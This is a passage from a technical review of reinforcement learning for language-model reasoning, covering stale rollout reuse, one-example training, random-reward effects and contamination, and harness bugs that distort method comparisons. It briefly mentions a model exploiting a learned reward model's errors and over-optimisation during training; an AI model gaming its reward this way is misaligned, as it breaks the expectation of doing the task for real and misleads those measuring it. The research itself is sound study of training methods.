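A small study by Parthasarathy, *How Much Stale Rollout Reuse Can Verifier-Based RLOO Tolerate?*, also supports this. It varied the replay ratio, the age limit and the cap on the importance ratio together on Countdown. With a replay ratio of 2, an age limit of 2 and a cap of 1, training reached the top score in its comparison group with about a third of the fresh answers. Heavier reuse needed a tighter cap, so a cap that is safe when the learner uses each sample once may be unsafe when it uses each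 one several times.

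## Training on few examples many times

Besides reusing old answers from a replay buffer, a training run can generate new answers to the same few prompts at every step. These answers are varied and nearly fresh, but the model might memorise those few problems and learn little else.

### One problem, a thousand new answers per step

In *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a small maths model, on a single problem. At each step, the model wrote 8 new answers to each of 128 copies of the problem, or 1,024 in total. The researchers made eight updates on these answers, so none was more than seven updates old when used.

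| Training problems | MATH-500 | Average of six maths benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 36.0% | 17.6% |
| Wind problem | 72.8% | 35.0% |
| A geometry problem | 73.6% | 35.7% |
| Both | 74.8% | 36.6% |
| 1,209 problems, including both | 73.6% | 35.9% |

Wang and colleagues found these problems by training on the full set for 500 steps and ranking each problem by how much its accuracy varied. The choice of problem mattered less than the ranking suggests. Of 14 problems tested alone, 12 raised accuracy on MATH-500 by at least 28 points. The other two were a problem with a wrong reference answer and one that the model almost never solved. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that one-example training does not save compute and may need more.

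By step 100, the model was solving its training problem nearly every time, but its test accuracy kept rising. Training on the wind problem raised the benchmark average by another 3.4 points between steps 100 and 1,540, and training on the geometry problem raised it by 9.9 points between steps 500 and 2,000. By step 1,860, the model had written about 1.9 million answers to the wind problem, and its latest ones had degenerated into correct working mixed with multilingual gibberish. Its answers to test problems were still readable, and it scored 74% on MATH-500.

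GRPO learns nothing from a group whose answers are all correct, so the late progress must come from occasional failures. Wang and colleagues credit an entropy bonus, a term in the loss that favours a wider spread of next-token probabilities and so keeps the model making a few mistakes. At a training accuracy of 99.5%, about 5 of the 128 groups would still contain a failure, and such rare failures carry a large weight. Without the bonus, accuracy improved little after step 150. The bonus added 2.3 points to the average, and a higher sampling temperature added another 0.8.

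They hypothesise that the solved problem then acts as a regulariser. As the model tries new ways of reasoning, training would penalise those that lead to a wrong answer on the one problem being checked. They leave a rigorous analysis to later work.

### How one prompt can be enough

Early in training, answers to a single prompt vary widely. The reference answer to the wind problem is 12.8, although 12.7 is more accurate. The starting model gave 12.8 in 6.3% of samples and 12.7 or 12.70 in 57.8%. At a success rate of 6.3%, about 52 of the 128 groups contain at least one success, so the model can already learn from many groups in the first batch.

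The reasoning also varies, and this variation seems to matter. Wang and colleagues reduced the problem to its hardest step, computing the cube root of 2,048. Training on that step alone gave a benchmark average of 30.0%, compared with 35.0% for the full problem. They attribute the difference to the full problem's wider range of possible solutions.

Training on few examples may also work because it strengthens skills the model already has. *Reshaping Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) found that the reasoning patterns with the highest success rates became more common after RL. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) concludes that RL changes the distribution of final outputs but not the model's internal representations of arithmetic errors. If training mainly selects among existing reasoning patterns, one problem can be enough, as long as the patterns that solve it also help with other problems.

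A test without any training supports this. Wang and colleagues put the wind problem and the model's own solution into the prompt as a worked example. This raised the 7-billion-parameter version's score on MATH-500 from 51.0% to 75.4%, which is most of the gain from RL on the same problem, which raised it to 79.2%. The smaller version reached only 59.0% with the worked example, compared with 72.8% with RL.

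### Small sets and repeated passes

Training on a few problems often works better than training on one. The 7-billion-parameter model averaged 40.2% when trained on one problem, 42.5% with four and 42.8% with the full set. A 1.5-billion-parameter model already trained on long worked solutions rose from 37.4% to 44.3% with one problem and to 47.9% with 16. With one problem, its performance declined after about 100 steps.

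*Resource-Efficient Reinforcement for Reasoning Large Language Models via Dynamic One-Shot Policy Refinement* (2026) compared training sets of different sizes and found that all gave similar accuracy except the smallest, which had 8 samples. Other work got better results from a single sample, which suggests that the choice of problems and the training set-up still matter. *Beyond Variance* (2026) warns that selecting problems by how much their results vary can be sensitive to sampling noise, and instead pairs prompts to produce both positive and negative learning signals.

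Baroian and Berger (2026), in *Prompt Replay*, tested heavy reuse of prompts in larger sets. Their method stores prompts that the model solves between 25% and 75% of the time and generates new answers whenever it reuses one. It could fill three quarters of a batch with reused prompts and reuse each one up to 15 times. On Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-8B, accuracy rose faster at first but levelled off earlier than with ordinary training. In two of three experiments, ordinary training ran for longer and levelled off about two points higher. Baroian and Berger suspect the model overfitted to a small number of prompts.

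Repeated passes over an ordinary dataset are a milder form of reuse. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) describes about 13 passes over problems in Dafny, a programming language with built-in proof checking. Reward on held-out problems peaked at 0.58 at step 430, after which training showed signs of over-optimisation. *Where and What to Reward?* (2026) compared models after 1, 5, 10 and 15 passes. After one pass, scores on a coding benchmark ranged from 7.3% to 73.2%, mostly because some runs had learned the answer format sooner. From the fifth pass on, coding and maths scores were similar across runs. A comparison of reuse after a single pass can therefore largely measure how quickly a model learns the format.

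Repetition can also help in supervised fine-tuning, where the answers stay fixed. *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) found that accuracy on reasoning tasks kept rising with more passes over the same data, even as the loss on held-out examples got worse. Repeating a small dataset also caused less forgetting than training on more data.

### Random rewards also work on some models

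The main objection to the one-example results is that some Qwen models improve even when the reward carries no information. *Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li et al., 2025) reports that training Qwen2.5-Math-7B with random rewards raised its MATH-500 accuracy by 21.4 points, over 80% of the 26.0-point gain from training on one carefully chosen problem. Correct rewards raised accuracy by 29.1 points, rewarding incorrect answers by 24.1, and rewarding only the format by 13.8.

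Baroian and Berger found that training Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on the same 32 prompts at every step worked at least as well as training it on 13,000. They attributed this to spurious-reward effects, treated their tests on that model as invalid, and used other models for their main results.

With fresh samples, a random reward pushes equally often in both directions, so its expected update is zero. Shao and colleagues attribute the gain from random rewards to clipping. Suppose the older policy gave a token a probability of 0.9. The token's probability cannot exceed 1, so its importance ratio cannot reach the upper clipping limit of 1.2, and clipping never blocks an upward push. But clipping does block downward pushes once the probability falls below 0.72. For a token that started at 0.1, clipping can block pushes in both directions. Likely behaviour therefore tends to become more likely. In these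 runs, the share of answers that reasoned in program code rose from 65% to over 90%. This bias appears only when samples are slightly stale, because every ratio is 1 on the first update.

Others dispute this explanation. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on faulty rewards, summarises an argument that the clipping bias is too small to carry a signal. It also describes evidence of contamination, meaning that the model had been trained on the test problems before RL. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could reconstruct the rest for 54.6% of the problems, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) proposes that spurious rewards activate memorised answers.

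The gains from random rewards largely disappeared on AIME 2025, an exam held after the model's release. One-example training also did little on this exam. It raised the smaller Qwen model's score from 4.6% to 7.1%, a gain of less than one problem, and the larger model's score from 6.7% to 10.8%. Training on the full set raised the larger model's score to 14.6%.

Contamination cannot explain everything. In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained two checkpoints of OLMo-2-7B on newly generated arithmetic problems, one from the end of general pre-training and one from slightly later. Both received the same stored answers and random rewards. When the answers came from the earlier checkpoint, the later one rose from 13.5% to 80.0% in its best run, while the earlier one never ended above 9.5%. Over 16 runs, the average gain was only 4.5 points for the later checkpoint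 and 0.6 for the earlier one, so the best run mostly shows what is possible by luck.

In another test, Mao and colleagues replaced the question with random tokens but kept the instruction to solve a maths problem. The best of 32 runs raised accuracy from 20.5% to 68.5%. Without the instruction, accuracy never exceeded 23%. Training on a prompt can evidently help even if the prompt contains no problem.

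### What a correct reward adds

Wang and colleagues varied the reference answer to test how much of the one-example gain depends on the reward. With 12.8 as the reference answer, the smaller model's best score on MATH-500 was 74.8%, and with the more accurate 12.7 it was 73.4%. With a number that the model never produced, so that no answer earned a reward, it still reached 64.4%, about the same as with the entropy bonus alone. With 4, a wrong answer that the model could learn to give, it reached only 57.0%. The correct reward therefore accounted for about 10 points of a total gain of nearly 39.

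Much of the rest came from getting the model to finish its answers properly. At the start, only about 60% of its MATH-500 answers put a result in the required box, and about 40% ended in repetition. Rewarding any readable answer, right or wrong, raised accuracy to 65.4%. Accuracy rose by almost the same amount when a second language model graded the answers and ignored the box, so the model was not simply moving correct answers into it.

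### Other models and harder tasks

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Mirage or Method?*, compared random rewards, one-example training and full datasets on two model families. They trained the models on maths problems for the maths test and on logic puzzles for the other tests. SynLogic is a set of logic puzzles. In the "operations" problems, the model must apply newly defined mathematical symbols. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

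| Model and task | Start | Random rewards | One example | Full dataset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, MATH-500 | 40.8 | 57.5 | 65.2 | 71.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, operations | 27.2 | 53.6 | 69.2 | 82.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, SynLogic | 1.5 | 10.2 | 0.8 | 42.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, MATH-500 | 32.5 | 26.8 | 30.3 | 38.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, operations | 60.4 | 69.2 | 69.2 | 76.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, SynLogic | 0.8 | 0.0 | 0.8 | 21.0 |

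Training on the full dataset gave the best results every time, and on SynLogic it was the only training that helped much. Wu and colleagues conclude that training on one example works where the starting model already has a high pass@k, meaning it can often find a correct answer in several attempts. They found no sign of contamination in the operations problems, yet both models improved on them even with random rewards.

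The SynLogic comparison is less decisive than it looks because the starting model never solved the chosen puzzle in the initial samples, so there was little or no reward to learn from. This also makes it hard to attribute the large gains on operations to that puzzle. A follow-up with puzzles that the models sometimes solved is better evidence. In that experiment, accuracy rose quickly on the training puzzle and on others of the same type, but not on different types.

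Wang and colleagues got one-example training to work on Llama-3.2-3B, but gains were small even with the full training set. The model's average score rose from 17.5% to 19.0% with one problem, 21.0% with two and 19.8% with the full set. Training was unstable, and performance fell before step 200 in almost all runs.

Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *One Sample to Rule Them All*, make the strongest claim for training on a single prompt. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on one invented problem that combines DNA, chemical bonds and light. The model's average score across eight subject areas rose from 6.4% to 30.8%, while training on the MATH dataset gave 19.5%. But the starting model scored 5.1% in biology, below the 10% expected from guessing on ten-option multiple-choice questions, probably because the grading program could not read many of its answers.

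Lyu (2026), in *Same Answer, New Box*, measured this effect on models trained with full datasets. A version of Qwen2.5-7B gained 30.6 points on science questions when the grading program read only boxed answers, but 9.8 points when the program also read answers in the text. Across four pairs of models, 82% of the reported gain on multiple-choice questions outside maths came from the format. Regrading Li and colleagues' stored answers with a program that reads both kinds of answer would show how much of their gain did not come from the format.

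Chandak, Goel and Prabhu examined seven popular RL papers, including those on one-example training and spurious rewards, and found that most reported lower maths scores for the starting models than official or standardised evaluations did. In several cases, the trained model scored below the correctly evaluated starting model.

### Few prompts and narrow outputs

One-example training uses a single prompt but many new answers. Wang and colleagues generate 1,024 per step, and Li and colleagues generate 2,048. The method's success is therefore evidence that a model can learn from few prompts, but it doesn't show that a few stored answers would be enough. It also doesn't settle whether the model's own outputs become less varied.

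Evidence on whether higher entropy helps is mixed. A moderate entropy bonus improved one-example training, and entropy rose late in those runs, but training on the bonus alone soon made the model output random text. Varied outputs are also of little use if the model rarely finds a correct answer. Wu and colleagues found that training only on failures kept entropy higher, but Qwen2.5-7B still scored 1.5% on SynLogic, while training only on successes raised its score to 24.8%.

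Pass@k is the more direct test, but the benchmark scores for trained models in this section all measure accuracy on single attempts. Wang and colleagues cite earlier work in which RL-trained models fell further behind their starting models as k increased, which fits the view that training makes existing skills more reliable without adding new ones. Models trained on one prompt could lose more of their range than models trained on thousands, or they could lose less because the entropy bonus keeps them exploring. Comparing the two groups at a large k, with equal pass@1 and on problems newer than the models, would show which is true.

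## Why comparisons between methods disagree

Published tests of stale data contradict each other. In some runs by Song and colleagues, clipped GRPO collapsed with samples at most 7 updates old, yet in the M2PO experiments it kept most of its accuracy at a lag of 256. M2PO also worked at a lag of 256 in those experiments, but it collapsed at a lag of 12 in *Stable Asynchrony*. Different models and learning rates explain part of the disagreement, as do errors in the code around the loss and different ways of counting lag.

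### Four faults in one comparison

*Probe the Harness* (Pan, 2026) describes a new method, self-anchored normalisation (SAN), whose lead mostly disappeared once Pan checked the scripts and logs line by line. SAN needs no probabilities from μ. It weights each token by its surprisal, the negative log-probability under the learner. A token whose surprisal exceeds the answer's mean gets a weight of mean/surprisal, and every other token gets a weight of 1. If four tokens have surprisals of 0.1, 0.1, 0.2 and 3.6, the mean is 1.0 and the last token's weight is 0.28. SAN then divides the weighted average surprisal by its own value, held constant, as ASymPO does. It treats successes and failures alike. Two variants, SAN⁺ and SANref, also use a frozen reference model.

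Pan compared SAN with PPO clipping and truncated importance sampling (TIS, here with each token's ratio capped at 2). In the main tests, Pan trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on school maths for 100 updates in two systems: verl, an open-source training library, and a small single-GPU trainer. SAN performed best in both. In the table, the verl rows show each run's test accuracy and the last row shows the success rate on training problems, all in per cent.

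| Set-up | Baseline before the checks | TIS after the checks | SAN or variant |
|---|---|---|---|
| verl, S = 96 | "PPO": 11.4, 28.0, 9.9 | 76.4, 78.1, 78.5 | SAN⁺: 77.3, 75.2, 77.2 |
| verl, S = 64 | TIS: 76.3, 77.6, 77.0 | 76.3, 78.5, 80.8 | SAN: 80.5, 80.6, 78.7 |
| Single GPU, samples 32 updates old | TIS: 0.2, 0.0, 0.2, 0.2 | 70, 70 | SAN: 83, 83 |

The baseline that failed at S = 96 was effectively GRPO without any correction for staleness, although it was meant to be PPO with clipping. In verl, the denominator of the importance ratio can use probabilities recorded during generation or ones the learner recomputes at the start of each update. Pan chose recomputation and made one update per batch, so the numerator and denominator came from the same weights. Every ratio was therefore 1, however old the samples were, and clipping removed no tokens in any of the 21 baseline runs with stale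 samples. Yet the KL divergence at S = 96 reached 7 to 9 nats (units of the natural logarithm) per token, so the learner had made a typical sampled token over 1,000 times less likely. TIS, which uses the recorded probabilities, matched SAN⁺ by the end of training.

Clipping against the recorded probabilities seems to prevent such a crash. In *Gibbs-Gap Policy Optimization for Off-Policy RL with Verifiable Rewards*, Zhang and Zhang (2026) trained Qwen3-1.7B this way with GRPO. Average accuracy on five maths benchmarks hardly changed between S = 8 and S = 64, and fell only from 42.6% to 39.0% at S = 128. In *Single-Rollout Asynchronous Optimization for Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, GRPO collapsed near step 160 when the denominator came from the latest old policy, but trained stably with the recorded probabilities. The stable version also discarded all tokens outside a set range, so the comparison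 does not isolate the effect of the denominator. Pan found that the baselines in several published studies, including those by Song and colleagues and the M2PO team, use the recorded probabilities, so this fault doesn't explain their disagreements.

Reporting only each run's best checkpoint could have hidden the crash. The uncorrected runs at S = 96 peaked at 73 to 74%, only a few points below SAN⁺'s best, before falling below 30%. The M2PO experiments and *How Off-Policy Can GRPO Be?* report the best checkpoint, while Zhang and Zhang report the last.

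At S = 64, the launch script overwrote the data seed in the TIS runs, so three runs labelled as different seeds used the same order of training problems, while the SAN runs used three different orders. With the seeds restored, the average lead of SAN and its variants over TIS shrank from 2.5 points to 0.9, and TIS was ahead on one of the three orders. With 1,319 test problems, a difference of 0.9 points could be due to chance.

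In the single-GPU trainer, each update was meant to use a batch generated 32 updates earlier. No batch was that old at the start, so the trainer used the oldest one it had. As a result, the first 33 updates all trained on the same 48 answers. The logged age of the data matched the plan throughout, and TIS failed only after update 50, when the repetition had already ended, which made the cause harder to find. Pan fixed the problem by generating 33 different batches before training began.

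SAN learned with both versions of the queue, but TIS did not. This is consistent with Parthasarathy's finding that heavier reuse needs a tighter cap on the ratio. However, even with the faulty queue, TIS failed in only one configuration. It reached 57% to 82% in four others, including some with 3- and 7-billion-parameter models.

Pan describes the SAN⁺ and SANref losses as changing only the reference value for a token's surprisal, but the code also changed the number that divides the loss. This does not alter any result, but comparing the variants cannot show which of the two changes mattered.

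### The margin that remained

After the corrections, SAN still led TIS by 7 to 10 points in the single-GPU trainer. On 256 test problems, SAN scored 75.4% and 77.0%, while TIS scored 68.4% and 67.2%. The basic ASymPO loss, without SAN's token weights, scored 71.5% and 70.7%. Adding only the weights raised its scores to 77.3% and 78.1%, slightly higher than full SAN.

Some of this gain may come from the size of the updates. Clipping shortened the gradient in 94 and 95 of 100 updates without the token weights, but in only 12 and 19 with them. When Pan gave all gradients the same length, the gain from the weights fell from 5.9 to 2.0 points in one run and from 7.4 to 6.3 in the other.

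The two systems differ in the KL penalty, learning rate, pattern of lag and batch size, and in whether generation and training use the same software. The learning rate alone probably does not explain the margin. When Pan doubled the learning rate in verl at S = 96, TIS reached 83.7% and SAN⁺ 73.3%, but each result comes from a single run. TIS stayed stable for all 100 updates in every corrected test, so these results don't show which method would stay stable longer on staler data.

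### One number, several lags

A reported staleness of 32 can mean at least four things:

| Meaning of "32" | Lag of the samples | Mean lag | Samples for each update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed age | 32 | 32 | New to the learner |
| Synchronisation interval | 0 to 31 | 15.5 | New to the learner |
| Updates on one batch | 0 to 31 | 15.5 | The same for 32 updates |
| Upper limit | 0 to 32 | Depends on the system | Usually new to the learner |

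Papers measure staleness differently. The M2PO experiments used a fixed sample age, Song and colleagues used a synchronisation interval, and Li and colleagues used an upper limit on staleness. *Enhancing Reasoning for Diffusion LLMs via Distribution Matching Policy Optimization* (2025) uses "24× stale" to mean 24 updates on one batch, which gives a mean lag of 11.5 updates.

A fixed age of k has the same mean lag as a synchronisation interval of S = 2k + 1. The M2PO experiments had a mean lag of 257.5, equivalent to S = 516, and Mu-GRPO's interval of 1,024 has a mean lag of 511.5. The mean lags therefore differ by a factor of about two, although the headline numbers, 256 and 1,024, differ by a factor of four.

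Short runs need a further correction, because no sample can be old at the start. In Pan's single-GPU trainer, the lag rises from 0 to 32 over the first 33 updates and stays there for the other 67, so the mean is (528 + 2,144)/100 = 26.7. In verl at S = 64, the lag rises from 0 to 63, resets and reaches 35 by the end, so the mean is (2,016 + 630)/100 = 26.5. The settings "32" and "64" therefore give almost the same average lag. The learner in the single-GPU trainer probably still drifted further from μ, because its learning rate was five times as high.

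Two runs with the same mean lag can still differ in which samples are old. In a fixed-age test, all samples are equally stale, but in an asynchronous system the longest answers tend to be the stalest. *Asynchronous LLM Post-Training* therefore includes both fixed delays and a simulated system in which lag is correlated with length. *Li²SAO* (2026) also reports the share of off-policy tokens, but counts a token as off-policy only if it is more than one version behind the learner.

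### What the comparison holds fixed

More staleness can look harmful or helpful depending on whether a comparison fixes the number of updates or the set of answers. In *How Off-Policy Can GRPO Be?*, the run that never refreshed its samples scored lowest when every run had 4,096 updates. With a fixed set of answers, smaller batches made the data staler but allowed more updates. Accuracy rose from 41.9% with 157 updates to 44.2% with 1,259 because the extra updates outweighed the harm from staleness.

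The length of training may explain another conflict. In *Turning Off-Policy Tokens On-Policy* (2026), accuracy fell for every algorithm as the number of updates per batch of new samples rose from 4 to 16. Those runs lasted 1,600 updates. Zhang and Zhang found GRPO unaffected up to S = 64, but in runs of 8,000 updates. If staleness mainly slows learning, a model trained on stale samples has more time to catch up in a longer run.

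A secondary setting can reverse a ranking. Zhang and Zhang's own method, GGPO, and its closest competitor, AGRO, both use losses that make reward minus a KL penalty equal across answers. With a fixed anchor, GRPO scored 42.6%, AGRO 41.5% and GGPO 33.0%. When Zhang and Zhang reset the anchor to the current learner every 160 updates, GGPO scored 46.6%, AGRO 45.1% and GRPO 42.4%. GGPO still scored 46.4% under that schedule at S = 128, where GRPO with TIS scored 40.7%. These results support GGPO's loss only in combination with the refresh schedule.

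### The main tests side by side

| Study | Parameters | Task | Lag (mean) | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Song and colleagues | 1B–8B | Maths | S = 8–32 (3.5–15.5) | GRPO collapsed unless the learning rate was low enough |
| *Stable Asynchrony* | 7B | Maths | At most 10 | Truncated importance weights collapsed, VCPO stayed stable |
| Noukhovitch and colleagues | 0.4B–2.8B | Summaries, learned reward | S up to 64 (31.5) | PPO got worse, online DPO was more robust |
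| Arnal and colleagues | 3B, 8B | Maths | S = 250 (124.5) | Collapse with the group mean as baseline, stable just below it |
| Ritter and colleagues | 14B | Code | No refresh for about 400 updates (about 200) | OAPL matched a model trained with a form of GRPO |
| Zheng and colleagues | 1.7B–32B | Maths | Fixed age of 256–259 (257.5) | GRPO lost 3–11 points, M2PO at most 0.5 |
| *How Off-Policy Can GRPO Be?* | 1.7B–8B | Maths | S = 1,024 (511.5) | GRPO lost 4–9 points, Mu-GRPO matched fresh GRPO on four of five models |
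| Le Roux and colleagues | 8B | School maths | No refresh during the pass | Plain REINFORCE collapsed, TOPR improved |

The mean lag does not predict the outcome. GRPO collapsed at some of the shortest lags in the table and lost accuracy without collapsing at some of the longest. The evidence is also narrow, because most of these tests used maths problems and none used a model with more than 32 billion parameters.

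### Large models, long tasks and learned rewards

Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) fills part of the gap at large scale. It describes asynchronous training of a 501-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model on tasks that include software engineering and terminal use. The median answer took about 12 minutes, but roughly one training step in five included an answer that took more than six hours. Sampled tokens were five updates old on average, and training with a GRPO-style method stayed stable.

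This lag produced little drift. The median KL divergence was 0.00022 nats per token, compared with 0.00009 immediately after a restart, when generation and training used the same weights. The peak in Pan's uncorrected runs was over 30,000 times as large. But even the small divergence in the Beam run adds up to about 2 nats over 10,000 tokens. Reflection AI reports no comparison of different lags. It also reused the expert choices made during generation and discarded answers that missed their deadlines. The run is good evidence that a very large model can tolerate a short lag under these conditions, but it doesn't show how long the lag can get before it causes problems.

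*Single-Rollout Asynchronous Optimization for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* tests a 30-billion-parameter model on SWE-Bench Verified, an agent task in which models repair real software. The model's score rose from 23.0% to 27.0% with the stable version of GRPO and to 29.8% with the new method, which trains on one answer per prompt. Its developers also used the method to train the 750-billion-parameter GLM-5.2. *BRACE* (2026) corrects the critic's training targets in asynchronous PPO and did best on 13 of 16 measures across four long tasks. Both papers compare methods rather than levels of staleness. *COPC* (2026) also compares methods on a search task, but it varies staleness on AIME 2025 math problems.

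Hoy, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Asynchrony Is Nearly Free for Evolution Strategies on Long-Horizon LLM Agentic Tasks*, varied the lag on an agent task, a simulated online shop. Accuracy fell only slightly even when all the measurements were stale. But evolution strategies try out random changes to the model's weights instead of using policy gradients, so we can infer little from this result about clipping, importance ratios or the treatment of failures. An experiment that trains a model with policy gradients on a long agent task and changes only the lag is still missing.

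The largest remaining gap in the evidence is how stale samples affect training with learned rewards. The main experiments that vary lag in this setting date from 2024 and used models with at most 2.8 billion parameters. *Rufus-Air* (2026) describes training against a learned reward model, but only on fresh answers. That stage comes last so that the model has less time to exploit the reward model's errors.

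Asymmetric methods also need to separate successes from failures, and a reward model's continuous scores have no natural dividing line. Shifting AsymRE's baseline by 0.1 is a modest change when rewards are +1 and −1, but it could be negligible or very large for a reward model whose scores have a different range.
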